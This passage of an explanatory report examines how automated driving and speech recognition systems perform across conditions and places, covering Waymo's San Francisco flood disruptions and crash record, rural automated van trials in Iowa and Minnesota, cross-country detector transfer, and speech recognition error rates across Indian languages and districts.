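Two months later, on the morning of Wednesday 18 November, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. At about 10:20, water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Several others had apparently stalled on the same street. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports, lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

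The Oak Street car stopped, as the San Antonio car should have done. This was probably safer for anyone inside than driving into the water, but it made the traffic jam worse. A human driver might have edged through the shallowest lane or turned round. Some human drivers also got into trouble in the storm, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at another junction at about 10:35.

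An hour and a half into a trip from North Beach to Mission Bay, across one side of the city, Edward Frazer's Waymo had pulled over more than ten times and still hadn't arrived. Frazer could no longer reach the company's support staff and suspected that too many people were calling. If so, the cars had a weakness that ordinary taxis, each with its own driver to sort out problems, don't share. When a flood stops a hundred robotaxis at once, they all need help from the same support centre.

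Waymo paused the service at about 11:00, around 40 minutes after the Oak Street incident. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. That probably limited the disruption, but the cars that stayed out still got stuck. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, also reports that several of them caused traffic jams.

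Waymo began its next suspension before the bad weather arrived, closing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of forecast storms and king tides, the highest tides of the year, which were due to peak on the Tuesday and Wednesday. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and the mayor thanked the company for its decision. Riders got some notice the evening before, but the pause presumably cancelled many trips that would have gone well. Waymo had also paused service in the area for a flash flood warning in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, so closing a whole city's service because of weather was not new, but the timing of closures changed within a week in November.

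Earlier that month, California had temporarily banned Waymo's cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo said none of these incidents caused an injury or a collision. Because of the ban, its Bay Area cars could use fewer roads by late November than before, even in good weather.

### The crash record and the weather it covers

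The best independent evidence on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, July 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, using data from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes.

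Counting crashes fairly was the difficult part, because companies must report even small incidents to the regulator, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. Until a rule change in 2025, even scraping a car's underside while entering a car park counted as a crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the announcement, takes its human figures from state databases of crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore went through 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. For instance, they counted any crash in which an airbag opened, but left out one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept only 22% of the crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

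Waymo's 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles work out to 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Chance can noticeably affect a count as small as 64, but it can't explain the whole difference. A standard 95% interval for the count runs from about 49 to 82, and even 82 crashes would put Waymo's rate 60% below the human one. This interval doesn't include the uncertainty from deciding which crashes to count.

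The results for single cities are much weaker. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on few miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. These numbers don't show that hills or fog make San Francisco twice as hard for the software as Phoenix.

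The comparison also covers a limited range of roads. 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on the website Electrek, reports that Waymo did not operate on freeways during the study. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so if the human mileage includes them, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Other differences favour Waymo. Half its crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes injure fewer people. Almost half its miles were driven without a passenger, so there were fewer people in the car who could be hurt. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, despite its lidar and radar, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night.

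IIHS's announcement gives no results by weather. None of the four cities has a snowy winter, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. If Waymo kept its cars off the road during severe storms, the record also contains few miles in those conditions, while the figures for human drivers include people who drove in any weather.

That difference could make Waymo look safer than it is, but probably only slightly. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 8 in storms, and drive 5% of their miles in storms. Leaving out the storms would lower their average from 4.2 to 4, or about 5%, which is much smaller than the 68% gap IIHS found. Waymo's advantage in ordinary conditions is therefore real, but nobody has shown that it extends to floods.

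In September 2026, Waymo gave an even more favourable figure, a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Both percentages can be right because IIHS counted a broader category of crashes.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, responded to the IIHS study by arguing that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". His point is fair for crashes, but the videos show a problem that the study was not designed to measure. Crash statistics don't include a car that blocks Oak Street without hitting anything, or a passenger who spends 90 minutes crossing San Francisco.

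### Preparing for snow

Waymo began in places with mild winters and is now opening in colder ones. *Creating an all-weather Driver*, which Waymo published in October 2025, describes how the company prepares. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and when it detects poor grip, it slows the car and adjusts its acceleration and braking. Each car also shares what it learns about the weather with the rest of the fleet in its city, so if one car slips on a bridge, the next could in principle slow down before crossing it.

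Waymo tests these abilities on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation, which can include conditions as rare as heavy snowfall in New Orleans. It had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and upstate New York. The company describes a single system that can handle both fog in San Francisco and snow in Denver. It also says it sets rules for when the cars will operate in each city, which suggests it expects the system's limits to differ between places.

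All of this is the company's own description, and it includes no results. The mileage is also much too small to show that the cars are safe in snow. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, drivers would average about 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles, so having none over that distance would be unremarkable. Waymo would need roughly 740,000 miles without a reportable crash to be 95% confident of beating that rate. If human drivers crash more often in snow, Waymo should be compared with a higher rate, and fewer miles would be enough.

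Outside experts see both strengths and weaknesses in automated cars. Nathir Rawashdeh, who researches computing at Michigan Technological University, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the cars see farther and in more detail than people and can see through fog. A colleague, Jeremy Bos, thought they drove better than people in many circumstances but added, "The one thing they don't do is adapt to new situations." A snowbank that has narrowed a street overnight is a new situation, although such snowbanks are fairly predictable in Minnesota. The most concrete outside evidence is that May Mobility has human drivers take over in snowstorms, but that concerns another company's vans, and Waymo's sensors and software may cope better.

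In September 2026 Waymo began gradually opening its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it started testing cars without drivers in downtown Detroit (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). This is the most direct form of local validation, since the cars will drive in the city's own snow. Denver's first winter with driverless public rides has barely begun, so it will be months before anyone can compare a full season's crashes or cancelled trips with those of a milder city.

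Tesla's robotaxis, which use cameras but no lidar or radar, have also appeared in Detroit. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) presents the two fleets as a contest between cheaper cars and cars with more sensors. The argument for cameras is that people drive with little more than their eyes, and that lower costs make large fleets affordable. Cheaper cars might also reach cities where an expensive fleet would never be profitable. The argument against is that a camera-only car has no independent way to measure distance when fog or snow obscures its view.

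Winter in Detroit could provide evidence on this, but only if both companies publish enough data. Companies must report crashes to the regulator but not the miles they drive, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. As of late July 2026, Tesla's cars had driven only 380,000 miles without a driver, according to 凤凰网科技. A winter with few reported Tesla crashes could mean either that cameras are enough in snow or that the cars didn't operate when it snowed.

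### What a suspension costs

Waymo has said that people need transport most when the weather is bad. A robotaxi company that suspends service in a storm therefore removes all its cars from a city at once, when demand is likely to be high. Some riders can drive, take a bus or pay for a taxi with a human driver. Suspensions are hardest on those who can't drive, or who have planned a hospital appointment or a night shift around the service. After the Atlanta pause, Waymo told WSB-TV that it knows "riders count on us every day" and doesn't make such decisions lightly.

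If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in ordinary rain, suspending service across a whole city because a few streets might flood also makes some people less safe by moving them into cars with human drivers. Ideally, Waymo would suspend service only on the streets at risk, but in Atlanta in May and San Francisco in November, it could not identify those streets quickly enough.

Suspending service can still be the better choice. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't take over and reverse out of rising water, and a stalled car can hold up ambulances as well as commuters. The good crash record comes mostly from other conditions, so it is no reason to trust the cars in a flood. Closing early, as Waymo did on 23 November, cancels more trips than closing late, but it leaves nobody sitting in a stationary car trying to reach support. It also makes sense when the authorities are asking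 everyone to stay at home.

The length of a closure also matters. San Francisco's first November suspension began within an hour of the trouble on Oak Street and concerned a single storm, while San Antonio had no service for almost five months. San Antonio's incident was more serious and exposed a defect that needed new software, which may explain the whole difference. But Waymo also had less to lose by keeping San Antonio closed, because it had only a few dozen cars there and hundreds in San Francisco. If companies reopen their largest markets first, smaller cities will wait longer after a failure even when the cars work equally well there.

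Income has little to do with most of this. Oak Street flooded even though San Francisco is wealthy, and Phoenix has few floods mainly because it is in a desert. But money does pay for bigger drains, more sensors and the years of testing that a new climate requires, so a poor city with San Antonio's weather would probably have a harder time attracting robotaxis at all. The same is true of rural areas, where most people have no robotaxi service.

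## Driving software on rural roads and in other countries

Driving software also has to handle differences other than weather, such as the size of other cars. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, found that differences in car size were the main reason software trained in one country misjudged cars in another. Rural roads in rich countries present different problems, and a shortage of passengers keeps self-driving services away from them as much as any technical limit does.

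### Cars of the wrong size

Wang and colleagues used five public collections of driving data, each with lidar scans and a labelled three-dimensional box around every car. KITTI comes from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and the other three from American cities. The researchers trained detectors on each collection to find cars and draw these boxes, then tested them on all five.

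A detection counted as correct if the volume shared by the drawn box and the true box was more than 70% of the volume they covered together. A box in the right place but 12% too small in length, width and height fills 68% (0.88³) of the true box, so it counts as a miss. When the boxes are compared from above, ignoring height, the overlap is 77% (0.88²), so the same box counts as a hit.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. On nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's data, a detector trained on that data scored 85.3 and one trained in Germany scored 11.9. When detections were judged from above, the first detector scored 90.1 and the second scored 45.2.

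The detectors mostly found the cars but drew boxes that fit badly. When the researchers required an overlap of only 40% on the German data, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the German one. Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while America's was a Ford pickup of about 5 metres. A sensor records only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. Resizing each box to the car's true size, without moving it, raised the German detector's score on Waymo's data from 11.9 to 77.1.

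That experiment required knowing the right answers, but a more practical correction needs only the average size of cars in the new place, which could come from sales figures. Wang and colleagues resized every car in the original training scans by the difference in average car size between the two places, then fine-tuned the detector on the altered scans. They also tried fine-tuning on just ten labelled scenes from the new place.

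| Trained on | Tested on | No correction | Cars resized | Ten local scenes | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (Germany) | Waymo (US) | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| KITTI (Germany) | Argoverse (US) | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| KITTI (Germany) | nuScenes (US and Singapore) | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo (US) | KITTI (Germany) | 13.1 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |

A cruder fix, adding the average difference to the finished boxes, lowered the Waymo-trained detector's score in Germany from 13.1 to 3.9. The detector was already drawing slightly smaller boxes for the smaller cars, so the correction made them too small.

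Crossing a border accounts for only part of these losses. The datasets were recorded with different lidar sensors, and Waymo's has about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes's. A detector trained on data from Miami and Pittsburgh scored only 40.2 on Waymo's data, which also comes from the United States. The scores are out of date because detectors have changed a great deal since 2020, but the experiment still gives good reason to look for a simple cause before concluding that software can't work in a country.

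### What Indian roads add

Resizing cars doesn't help software recognize autorickshaws if it has no category for them. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) presents 10,004 labelled images from drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. The roads often have muddy, unclear edges. Buffaloes walk on them, motorcycles carry several people, and pedestrians cross wherever they like. The labels include autorickshaws and animals, and they distinguish the road from flat ground beside it that a car could drive on if necessary.

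The models had to assign every pixel to a category such as "road" or "bus", and were again scored by overlap. A model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street images, scored 76 on that collection and 34 on the Indian images. The same kind of model trained on Indian images scored 70 on them. On the Indian images, the Cityscapes model scored 19 for buses, 30 for pedestrians and 72 for the road surface, while the Indian-trained model scored 78, 73 and 92. The Cityscapes model often labelled flat ground at the roadside as road, which could lead a car onto unsafe ground.

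These averages cover only 16 categories that the collections share, so they leave out the autorickshaws and animals that a European model can't label. The local model's score of 70 in India is not far below the 76 that Cityscapes' local model scored, so software can be trained to interpret Indian streets fairly well. The Indian model also transferred better. It scored 49 on Cityscapes, 27 points below the local model there, while the Cityscapes model scored 36 points below the local model in India. Training on varied streets may prepare a model for orderly ones better than the reverse, although the Indian collection also had twice as many images.

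Newer Indian results come largely from fixed traffic cameras. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that the best detector trained on 26,000 images from Indian traffic cameras scored 0.67 out of 1 on cars, buses and trucks, while a version trained on general-purpose photographs scored 0.40. These vehicles exist everywhere, so missing categories don't fully explain the gap.

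Data from the right country isn't always enough. *BMD-45* (2026) tested detectors on another set of Indian traffic-camera images. The best detector trained on Varma and colleagues' images from a moving car scored 0.46. Detectors trained on an older collection from Indian traffic cameras reached only 0.39, even though both the country and the camera position matched those of the test images.

None of these cameras steers a car, so a trial of a self-driving car in Bangalore would be better evidence than these scores. *IDD-3D* (2022) adds lidar scans of Indian traffic, which researchers could use to repeat the German-American experiment with Indian vehicles.

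### Gravel, trees and fast traffic in Iowa

About 19% of Americans live in rural areas, but nearly half of traffic deaths occur on rural roads, according to the University of Iowa's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America*, the website of a $7 million federally funded trial. The researchers fitted a Ford Transit van with automated driving equipment and drove it around a 48-mile (77 km) route 80 times between November 2021 and May 2023. The route included an interstate, small towns, an unmarked paved road and a gravel road. A safety driver sat at the wheel with a co-pilot alongside, and older people and people with disabilities rode as passengers.

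Missing lane lines were a minor problem because the van followed a detailed map using satellite positioning instead of looking for lines. In October 2022 it drove itself for 99% of the miles on both the unmarked road and the gravel (Carney, 2024, *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report*). But the team had put a lot of local knowledge into the map. They added virtual speed limits before bends and a blind hill. On the gravel, they moved the van's path 18 inches (46 cm) to the left because local drivers keep to the middle to avoid the loose edges.

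Drivers on such roads slow down and move over when they meet. The van could edge sideways around an obstacle, but its lidar detected oncoming vehicles too late for this to help much. In ten drives it met two vehicles on the gravel. It passed a large lorry by itself, but the safety driver took over when a pickup appeared on a hilly bend. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the van handles traffic on gravel. Omar Ahmad, who oversaw the study, told KIWA Radio that the van had trouble judging when to move to the middle of the road, especially in the wet (*UI research finds automated vehicles not yet ready for rural roads*).

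In the last 20 drives, the system drove between 96% and 100% of each trip, but *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024) lists 259 occasions on which the safety driver took over. This happened an average of 13 times per drive, or once every 3.7 miles, compared with 18 times per drive in October 2022. Only one takeover concerned driving on gravel. The most common reason was an attempt to turn while other vehicles were approaching, which accounted for 52 takeovers. Another 32 were for unsafe lane changes, and 27 were for parked vehicles that the van couldn't leave its lane to pass.

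Turns onto highways were hardest because the traffic was fast. A car at 55 mph (89 km/h) covers about 25 metres a second, so a van that needs eight seconds to complete a turn has to detect the car about 200 metres away. At one such junction, the van completed the turn by itself on only 10 of 20 drives. Some takeovers were probably unnecessary, since the safety driver had to decide before knowing what the van would do. Others were clearly needed, such as when the van started to move at a red light.

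Relying on satellites caused a different failure. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, so the van also received corrections based on a fixed station whose position is known. One night in May 2023, the corrected position became less accurate, and the van drifted right until it hit the rumble strips beyond the edge of its lane. The road had clear painted lines and an onboard camera was measuring the drift, but the driving software steered by the map. The team soon replaced the van's mobile router with one on another phone network, which suggests poor mobile reception was the cause.

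Trees can block satellite signals. In tests with a University of Minnesota car, *Autonomous Vehicle Challenges for the US Rural Midwest* (2025) found that corrected positions were accurate to within 10 centimetres on open rural roads, but the car sometimes lost the signal from every satellite under dense trees. Lidar can help by matching the car's surroundings to a stored scan, but the tests suggested that this works reliably only if someone has mapped the road beforehand. Someone also has to keep the map current, because a virtual speed limit before a bend is no use if the county has since moved the junction just beyond the bend.

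### A shuttle service in Grand Rapids

Grand Rapids, a Minnesota town of about 11,000 people, has had automated vans since October 2022. *goMARTI* (2025), a report by the state transport department (MnDOT), covers the service's first 27 months. Residents booked free rides by app or telephone. May Mobility, whose winter limits were discussed earlier, supplied the vans, and an operator always sat at the wheel.

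In January 2023 the vans drove themselves 30.5% of the time. By December the figure was 88.9%, and during 2024 it stayed between 87% and 93%. MnDOT attributes part of the improvement to better software and part to operators learning when they didn't need to step in. When the pilot ended, operators were still handling unprotected left turns, in which a vehicle crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Fast cross-traffic had also been the main difficulty in Iowa.

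The percentages apparently leave out days when operators did all the driving. The report gives 81.6% for June 2023, but technical problems caused seven such days that month, about a quarter of the days on which the vans ran. If the vans covered similar mileage each day, the true share could not have been much above 73%. Fully manual days fell from 24 in 2023 to 7 in 2024, so the service improved by this measure as well.

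MnDOT describes mobile coverage as essential for the vans and for booking them, and proposes a tool to help other towns check their own coverage. Distance from help also matters, especially in extreme cold. The service closes at −22°F (−30°C), partly because of the risk to passengers and operators. If a driverless car broke down on an empty road in such cold, an hour's wait for a recovery crew could be dangerous.

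### Why services start in cities

Quiet country roads might have been a sensible place to start services if technical difficulty were the only consideration. Iowa's gravel road caused very few takeovers. Most of the trouble came from junctions, lane changes and parked vehicles, which are much more common in cities. But cities also have slower cross-traffic, better mobile coverage and, most importantly, more passengers.

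The Grand Rapids figures show how passenger numbers can affect revenue separately from driving ability. The vans drove almost the same distance in 2023 and 2024, about 102,000 miles a year, while the number of riders rose from 5,685 to 11,566. The distance driven per rider fell from 18 miles to 9. If each rider had paid $10, revenue would have risen from $0.56 to $1.13 a mile. The software improved over the same period, but the extra revenue would have come almost entirely from more riders. In a dense city the next passenger is usually closer, so a car spends less time driving empty.

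Expanding to a new place also brings costs that hardly depend on the number of rides, such as mapping the roads, renting a depot and keeping a recovery crew nearby. In a city, an operator can spread these costs over hundreds of cars. The Grand Rapids service carried 1.3 riders per hour of service, and at that rate it would struggle to cover its costs even if the software never needed help.

Removing the operators would save less in the town than in a city, because they also lower the ramp and secure wheelchairs, which no self-driving vehicle can yet do, according to MnDOT. About 16% of the town's residents have a disability. The next phase has about $12 million in funding for three years. That is about $350 per rider at 2024 ridership, though the money also covers new vehicles, longer hours and research, and ridership will probably grow.

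Rural people still need the service. More than a million households in mainly rural counties have no private vehicle, according to *Automated Vehicles in Rural America* (Carney, Johnson-Kaiser and Ahmad, 2023). Those households are spread thinly, so a company that relies on fares will reach them late. Public funding can bring the service to rural areas first. Grand Rapids had its vans about three years before Waymo began testing in Minneapolis, according to an opinion piece in the Minnesota Star Tribune.

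### Driving with less of a map

Iowa's van depended on a map that people had adjusted bend by bend. In end-to-end driving, a single model learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path, usually with less help from a map. Such a model could in principle drive on a road nobody has mapped, or follow painted lines when satellite positioning fails.

These models still perform worse when moved to another country. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a model called SparseDrive only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The study measured path error, the average distance between the model's planned path and the one a human driver took, and collision rate, the share of planned paths that would have hit something. It then let the model adjust to the new streets during the test, without labelled local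 data.

| Place | Path error | After adjustment | Collision rate | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

Singapore is rich and its roads are well kept, so poverty can't explain the loss. One obvious difference is that Singaporeans drive on the left. Results also varied within Singapore, with a collision rate five times as high in Holland Village as in Queenstown. Adjustment removed between a tenth and about a third of the extra path error.

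The collision figures can't be read as crash rates, because these tests replay recorded drives and the model's mistakes never affect what happens next. Scores also differ between studies. *RoCA* (2025) also moved SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore and reports a path error of 0.544 metres, about half the figures above, presumably because it calculates the error differently. Its own method reduced that error to 0.492 metres and the collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096%. Both studies found that adaptation helps, and that finding is more reliable than either set of numbers.

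Larger models may adapt better to new places. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites work by Wayve, a British company that builds end-to-end driving systems, as evidence that large models can drive in a new city without local training if it resembles the cities they were trained on. Where traffic behaves very differently, they still need recordings of local people driving. A system trained in one American suburb would therefore be easier to extend to another than to Hyderabad.

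Researchers are trying to reduce the need for such recordings. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, generate artificial street scenes in the style of a new city and report steady improvements without any labelled local images. But their method requires a detailed map of the city, so a rural county would still face the cost of making one. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) concludes that training on data from a wider range of places helps more than training on more data. It tested whether a model could pick out complex traffic situations in unfamiliar American cities, which is easier than driving through them. If the result also holds for driving, a few hundred hours of recordings from Iowa could be more useful to a developer than another few hundred from Phoenix.

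In rural areas, end-to-end models could replace the cost of a hand-adjusted map with the cost of collecting varied driving data, which many towns could share. The models would not extend the range of a van's sensors on a 55 mph highway or increase ridership in Grand Rapids.

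## Speech recognition in India and Africa

Speech recognition software depends heavily on recordings of people who talk like its users, because it has no equivalent of the maps that driving systems can partly rely on where local data is scarce. In India, its errors vary far more with language and district than with income. In Africa, fine-tuning on a few dozen hours of local speech has closed much of the gap for many languages, but error rates mostly remain above 20%.

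### How a recogniser learns

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with written transcripts. Software cuts each recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice contains at different pitches. A neural network uses these measurements to estimate the probability of each letter or piece of a word, and training adjusts the network to make the correct transcript more probable. Developers now usually start from a model trained on many languages and fine-tune it on transcribed speech in the one they need. Many models also learn which words tend to follow one another, which helps them fill in unclear words but can also make them replace an unusual word with a common one.

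An unfamiliar accent changes which sounds go with which letters, and a dialect adds words missing from the training transcripts. When people switch between Hindi and English within a sentence, the model has to choose between two vocabularies and often two scripts. An ordinary phone line removes the frequencies above about 4,000 hertz, which carry much of the difference between "s" and "f", and background noise covers the quieter sounds. These problems often occur together. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested recognisers on 162 interviews recorded on Android phones at an Indian psychiatric hospital, where fans hum, voices overlap, and depression or mania can make patients speak unusually slowly or fast. Some recognisers did well on Indian English but failed on local or mixed speech.

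### Telephone conversations in 15 Indian languages

The word error rates of 4% in Nainital and 44% in Mannarakkat come from Voice of India, a benchmark released in April 2026. Bhogale and colleagues paid people across the country to hold unscripted telephone conversations in pairs, and kept 536 hours from 36,691 speakers of 15 languages. They grouped districts into 139 clusters and sampled each in proportion to its population. This can only hold within a language, because Hindi has many times more speakers than Bhojpuri but only about twice as much audio (47 hours against 23). The researchers favoured clips with rare words, so the test is somewhat harder than everyday talk. They also accepted several spellings of the same word, which makes the scoring fairer.

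The table gives word error rates for some of the 14 systems tested. Sarvam AI is an Indian company, and Indic Conformer is a free model from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

| System | Hindi | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8% | 36.0% | not supported |
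| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7% | 23.5% | not supported |
| Indic Conformer | 8.2% | 35.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

The lowest error rate for Maithili is about five times the lowest for Hindi. Many speakers of the two languages live side by side in Bihar and use the same phone networks, so poor equipment is unlikely to explain the gap. A shortage of training data is a more plausible explanation. The Indian census classes Bhojpuri under Hindi, and where a system had no Bhojpuri setting, the researchers had to use its Hindi one. Indic Conformer's tiny lead on Maithili is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because annotators produced the reference transcripts by correcting that model's drafts.

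Error rates also rose as sound quality fell. Bhogale and colleagues divided the clips into quarters by estimated quality. Gemini 3 Pro got 13.4% of words wrong in the best quarter and 23.4% in the worst, and ElevenLabs' system showed a similar rise. The true effect is probably larger, since the researchers had discarded the worst recordings. Very short clips were also difficult. Amazon's error rate was 10.5% on clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% on clips shorter than two, presumably because short clips provide little context. This is a problem for telephone services, which often ask callers for a single word or number.

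The effect of income was under 2% for Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio. By comparison, poor audio added about 10 percentage points, and switching from Hindi to Maithili added about 20.

The largest increase in error rates may come from moving away from home. Error rates were 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far to the south of Chhattisgarh, compared with 17% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33% for Amazon among Chhattisgarhi speakers overall. The migrants may mix Tamil words into their speech, or their recordings may differ in some other way. The Tamil Nadu sample must be very small, since only 349 people across 67 districts recorded Chhattisgarhi. If the result holds in a larger sample, companies will find it hard to fix with local data, because recordings of people in Tamil Nadu will mostly be in Tamil.

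### Districts that share a language

The map of Indian error rates mixes the effects of place and language. Most people in Nainital speak Hindi, and most in Mannarakkat speak Malayalam. Sarvam Audio, Gemini 3 Pro and Indic Conformer got between 19% and 26% of Malayalam words wrong overall, so error rates in Mannarakkat seem higher than language alone would explain. But the district figures are averages over four unnamed systems, some of which may be weaker than these three.

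*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, tested ten systems on all 22 of India's officially listed languages. It used 43 hours of speech recorded in the field from 5,099 people in 356 districts, plus 56 hours of difficult clips from internet videos. One of the systems, Indic Conformer, had an error rate of 54.9% in Koppal, in northern Karnataka, and 18.2% in Hassan, in the south of the same state, although Kannada is the main language of both. *Vimarsha* suggests that contact with Urdu and Marathi has changed the Kannada of the north. In Bihar, the system's error rate was 14.2% in Gaya and 35.0% in Begusarai.

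Results for individual districts in this benchmark are uncertain because the samples are small. The Kannada field recordings total 2.1 hours from 209 people in 22 districts, an average of about ten people and under six minutes of speech per district. One person with a bad microphone could noticeably raise a district's error rate. The pattern across the northern cluster is less likely to be due to chance, because Gadag (52.2%) and Dharwad (47.6%) had similar results to Koppal.

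On Vimarsha, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was more than 5 points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates. The other systems showed little of this gap, so it is not an inevitable result of how less educated people speak. Training data may be one reason the systems differ. AI4Bharat has collected recordings across India from people of different ages, occupations and levels of education, and Vimarsha's field recordings followed the same procedure. Indic Conformer's error rate varied by less than 2 points with age, sex, or whether the speaker lived in a town or the countryside.

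That similarity may also give Indic Conformer an advantage on this test. It had the lowest average error rate in Vimarsha, followed by two Sarvam products, whereas Sarvam Audio did clearly better than it in Voice of India. Vimarsha comes from researchers at IIT Madras and Sarvam AI, the organisations that developed these three systems, and Sarvam sells access to its models. The results may still be right, and the researchers have published the test so that others can check it. But a buyer choosing between Sarvam and a competitor should give more weight to an independent test.

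The internet videos in Vimarsha were much harder to transcribe than the field recordings. The best systems' error rates rose from 10–15% on the field recordings to 27–34% on the videos, and GPT-4o Transcribe's rose from 36% to 89%. Speech was on average about 7,400 times as powerful as the background noise in the field recordings, but only 12 times as powerful in the videos. However, the researchers chose many of the videos because three recognisers disagreed about them, so the increase in errors overstates the effect of ordinary street noise.

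In *A study on the impact of region specific data on the performance*, Basu, Pavan K J and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small multilingual models on speech from each of 25 districts, covering five languages. They tested each of the 50 resulting models on the other districts with the same language. Error rates were 1 to 10 percentage points higher there than in the model's own district, and distance between districts was a poor guide to errors. With the better of the two models, the average error rate rose from 31% to 34% for Hindi and from 65% to 71% for Maithili. The district used for training therefore affected error rates much less than whether the language had little data.

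Errors tended to increase with distance, but the relationship was weak. The correlation averaged 0.21 for one model and 0.30 for the other, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Distance therefore accounted for roughly 4% and 9% of the variation in error rates (the squares of those correlations).

Even this modest result is uncertain, because each language had only four to seven districts, and one unusual district can create or hide a trend. The amount of training speech also varied. For Maithili alone, it ranged from half an hour in Bhagalpur to more than five hours in Samastipur, so a model could do badly in other districts simply because it had little training data. The experiment supports collecting speech from more districts, but a developer deciding where to record next would do better to measure errors in each district than to choose by location.

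### When the wrong word is the name of the crop

Counting every mistake equally can hide the ones that matter most. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Chandrashekar M S, Singh and Pedapudi (2026) tested ten systems on 10,934 recordings from Farmer.Chat, a farming advice service. Farmers and agricultural advisers had made the recordings on their phones in Hindi, Telugu and Odia. All three researchers work for Digital Green, which runs Farmer.Chat but has no financial relationship with the makers of the systems.

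In the weighted error rate, each word has a weight from 1 for general vocabulary to 4 for crops, pests and farming practices. The rate is the total weight of the wrong words divided by the total weight of the words spoken. Suppose a farmer asks a ten-word question with one crop name and nine ordinary words, for a total weight of 13. Missing one ordinary word gives a weighted error rate of 1/13, or 8%, while missing the crop name gives 4/13, or 31%. The usual error rate is 10% in both cases.

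The weights changed the ranking. Google's Speech-to-Text had the lowest ordinary error rate for Hindi, at 16.2%, but its weighted rate was 24.5%, which put it fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher ordinary rate, 18.5%, but the lowest weighted rate, 13.3%, because fewer of its mistakes affected the words that an adviser needs.

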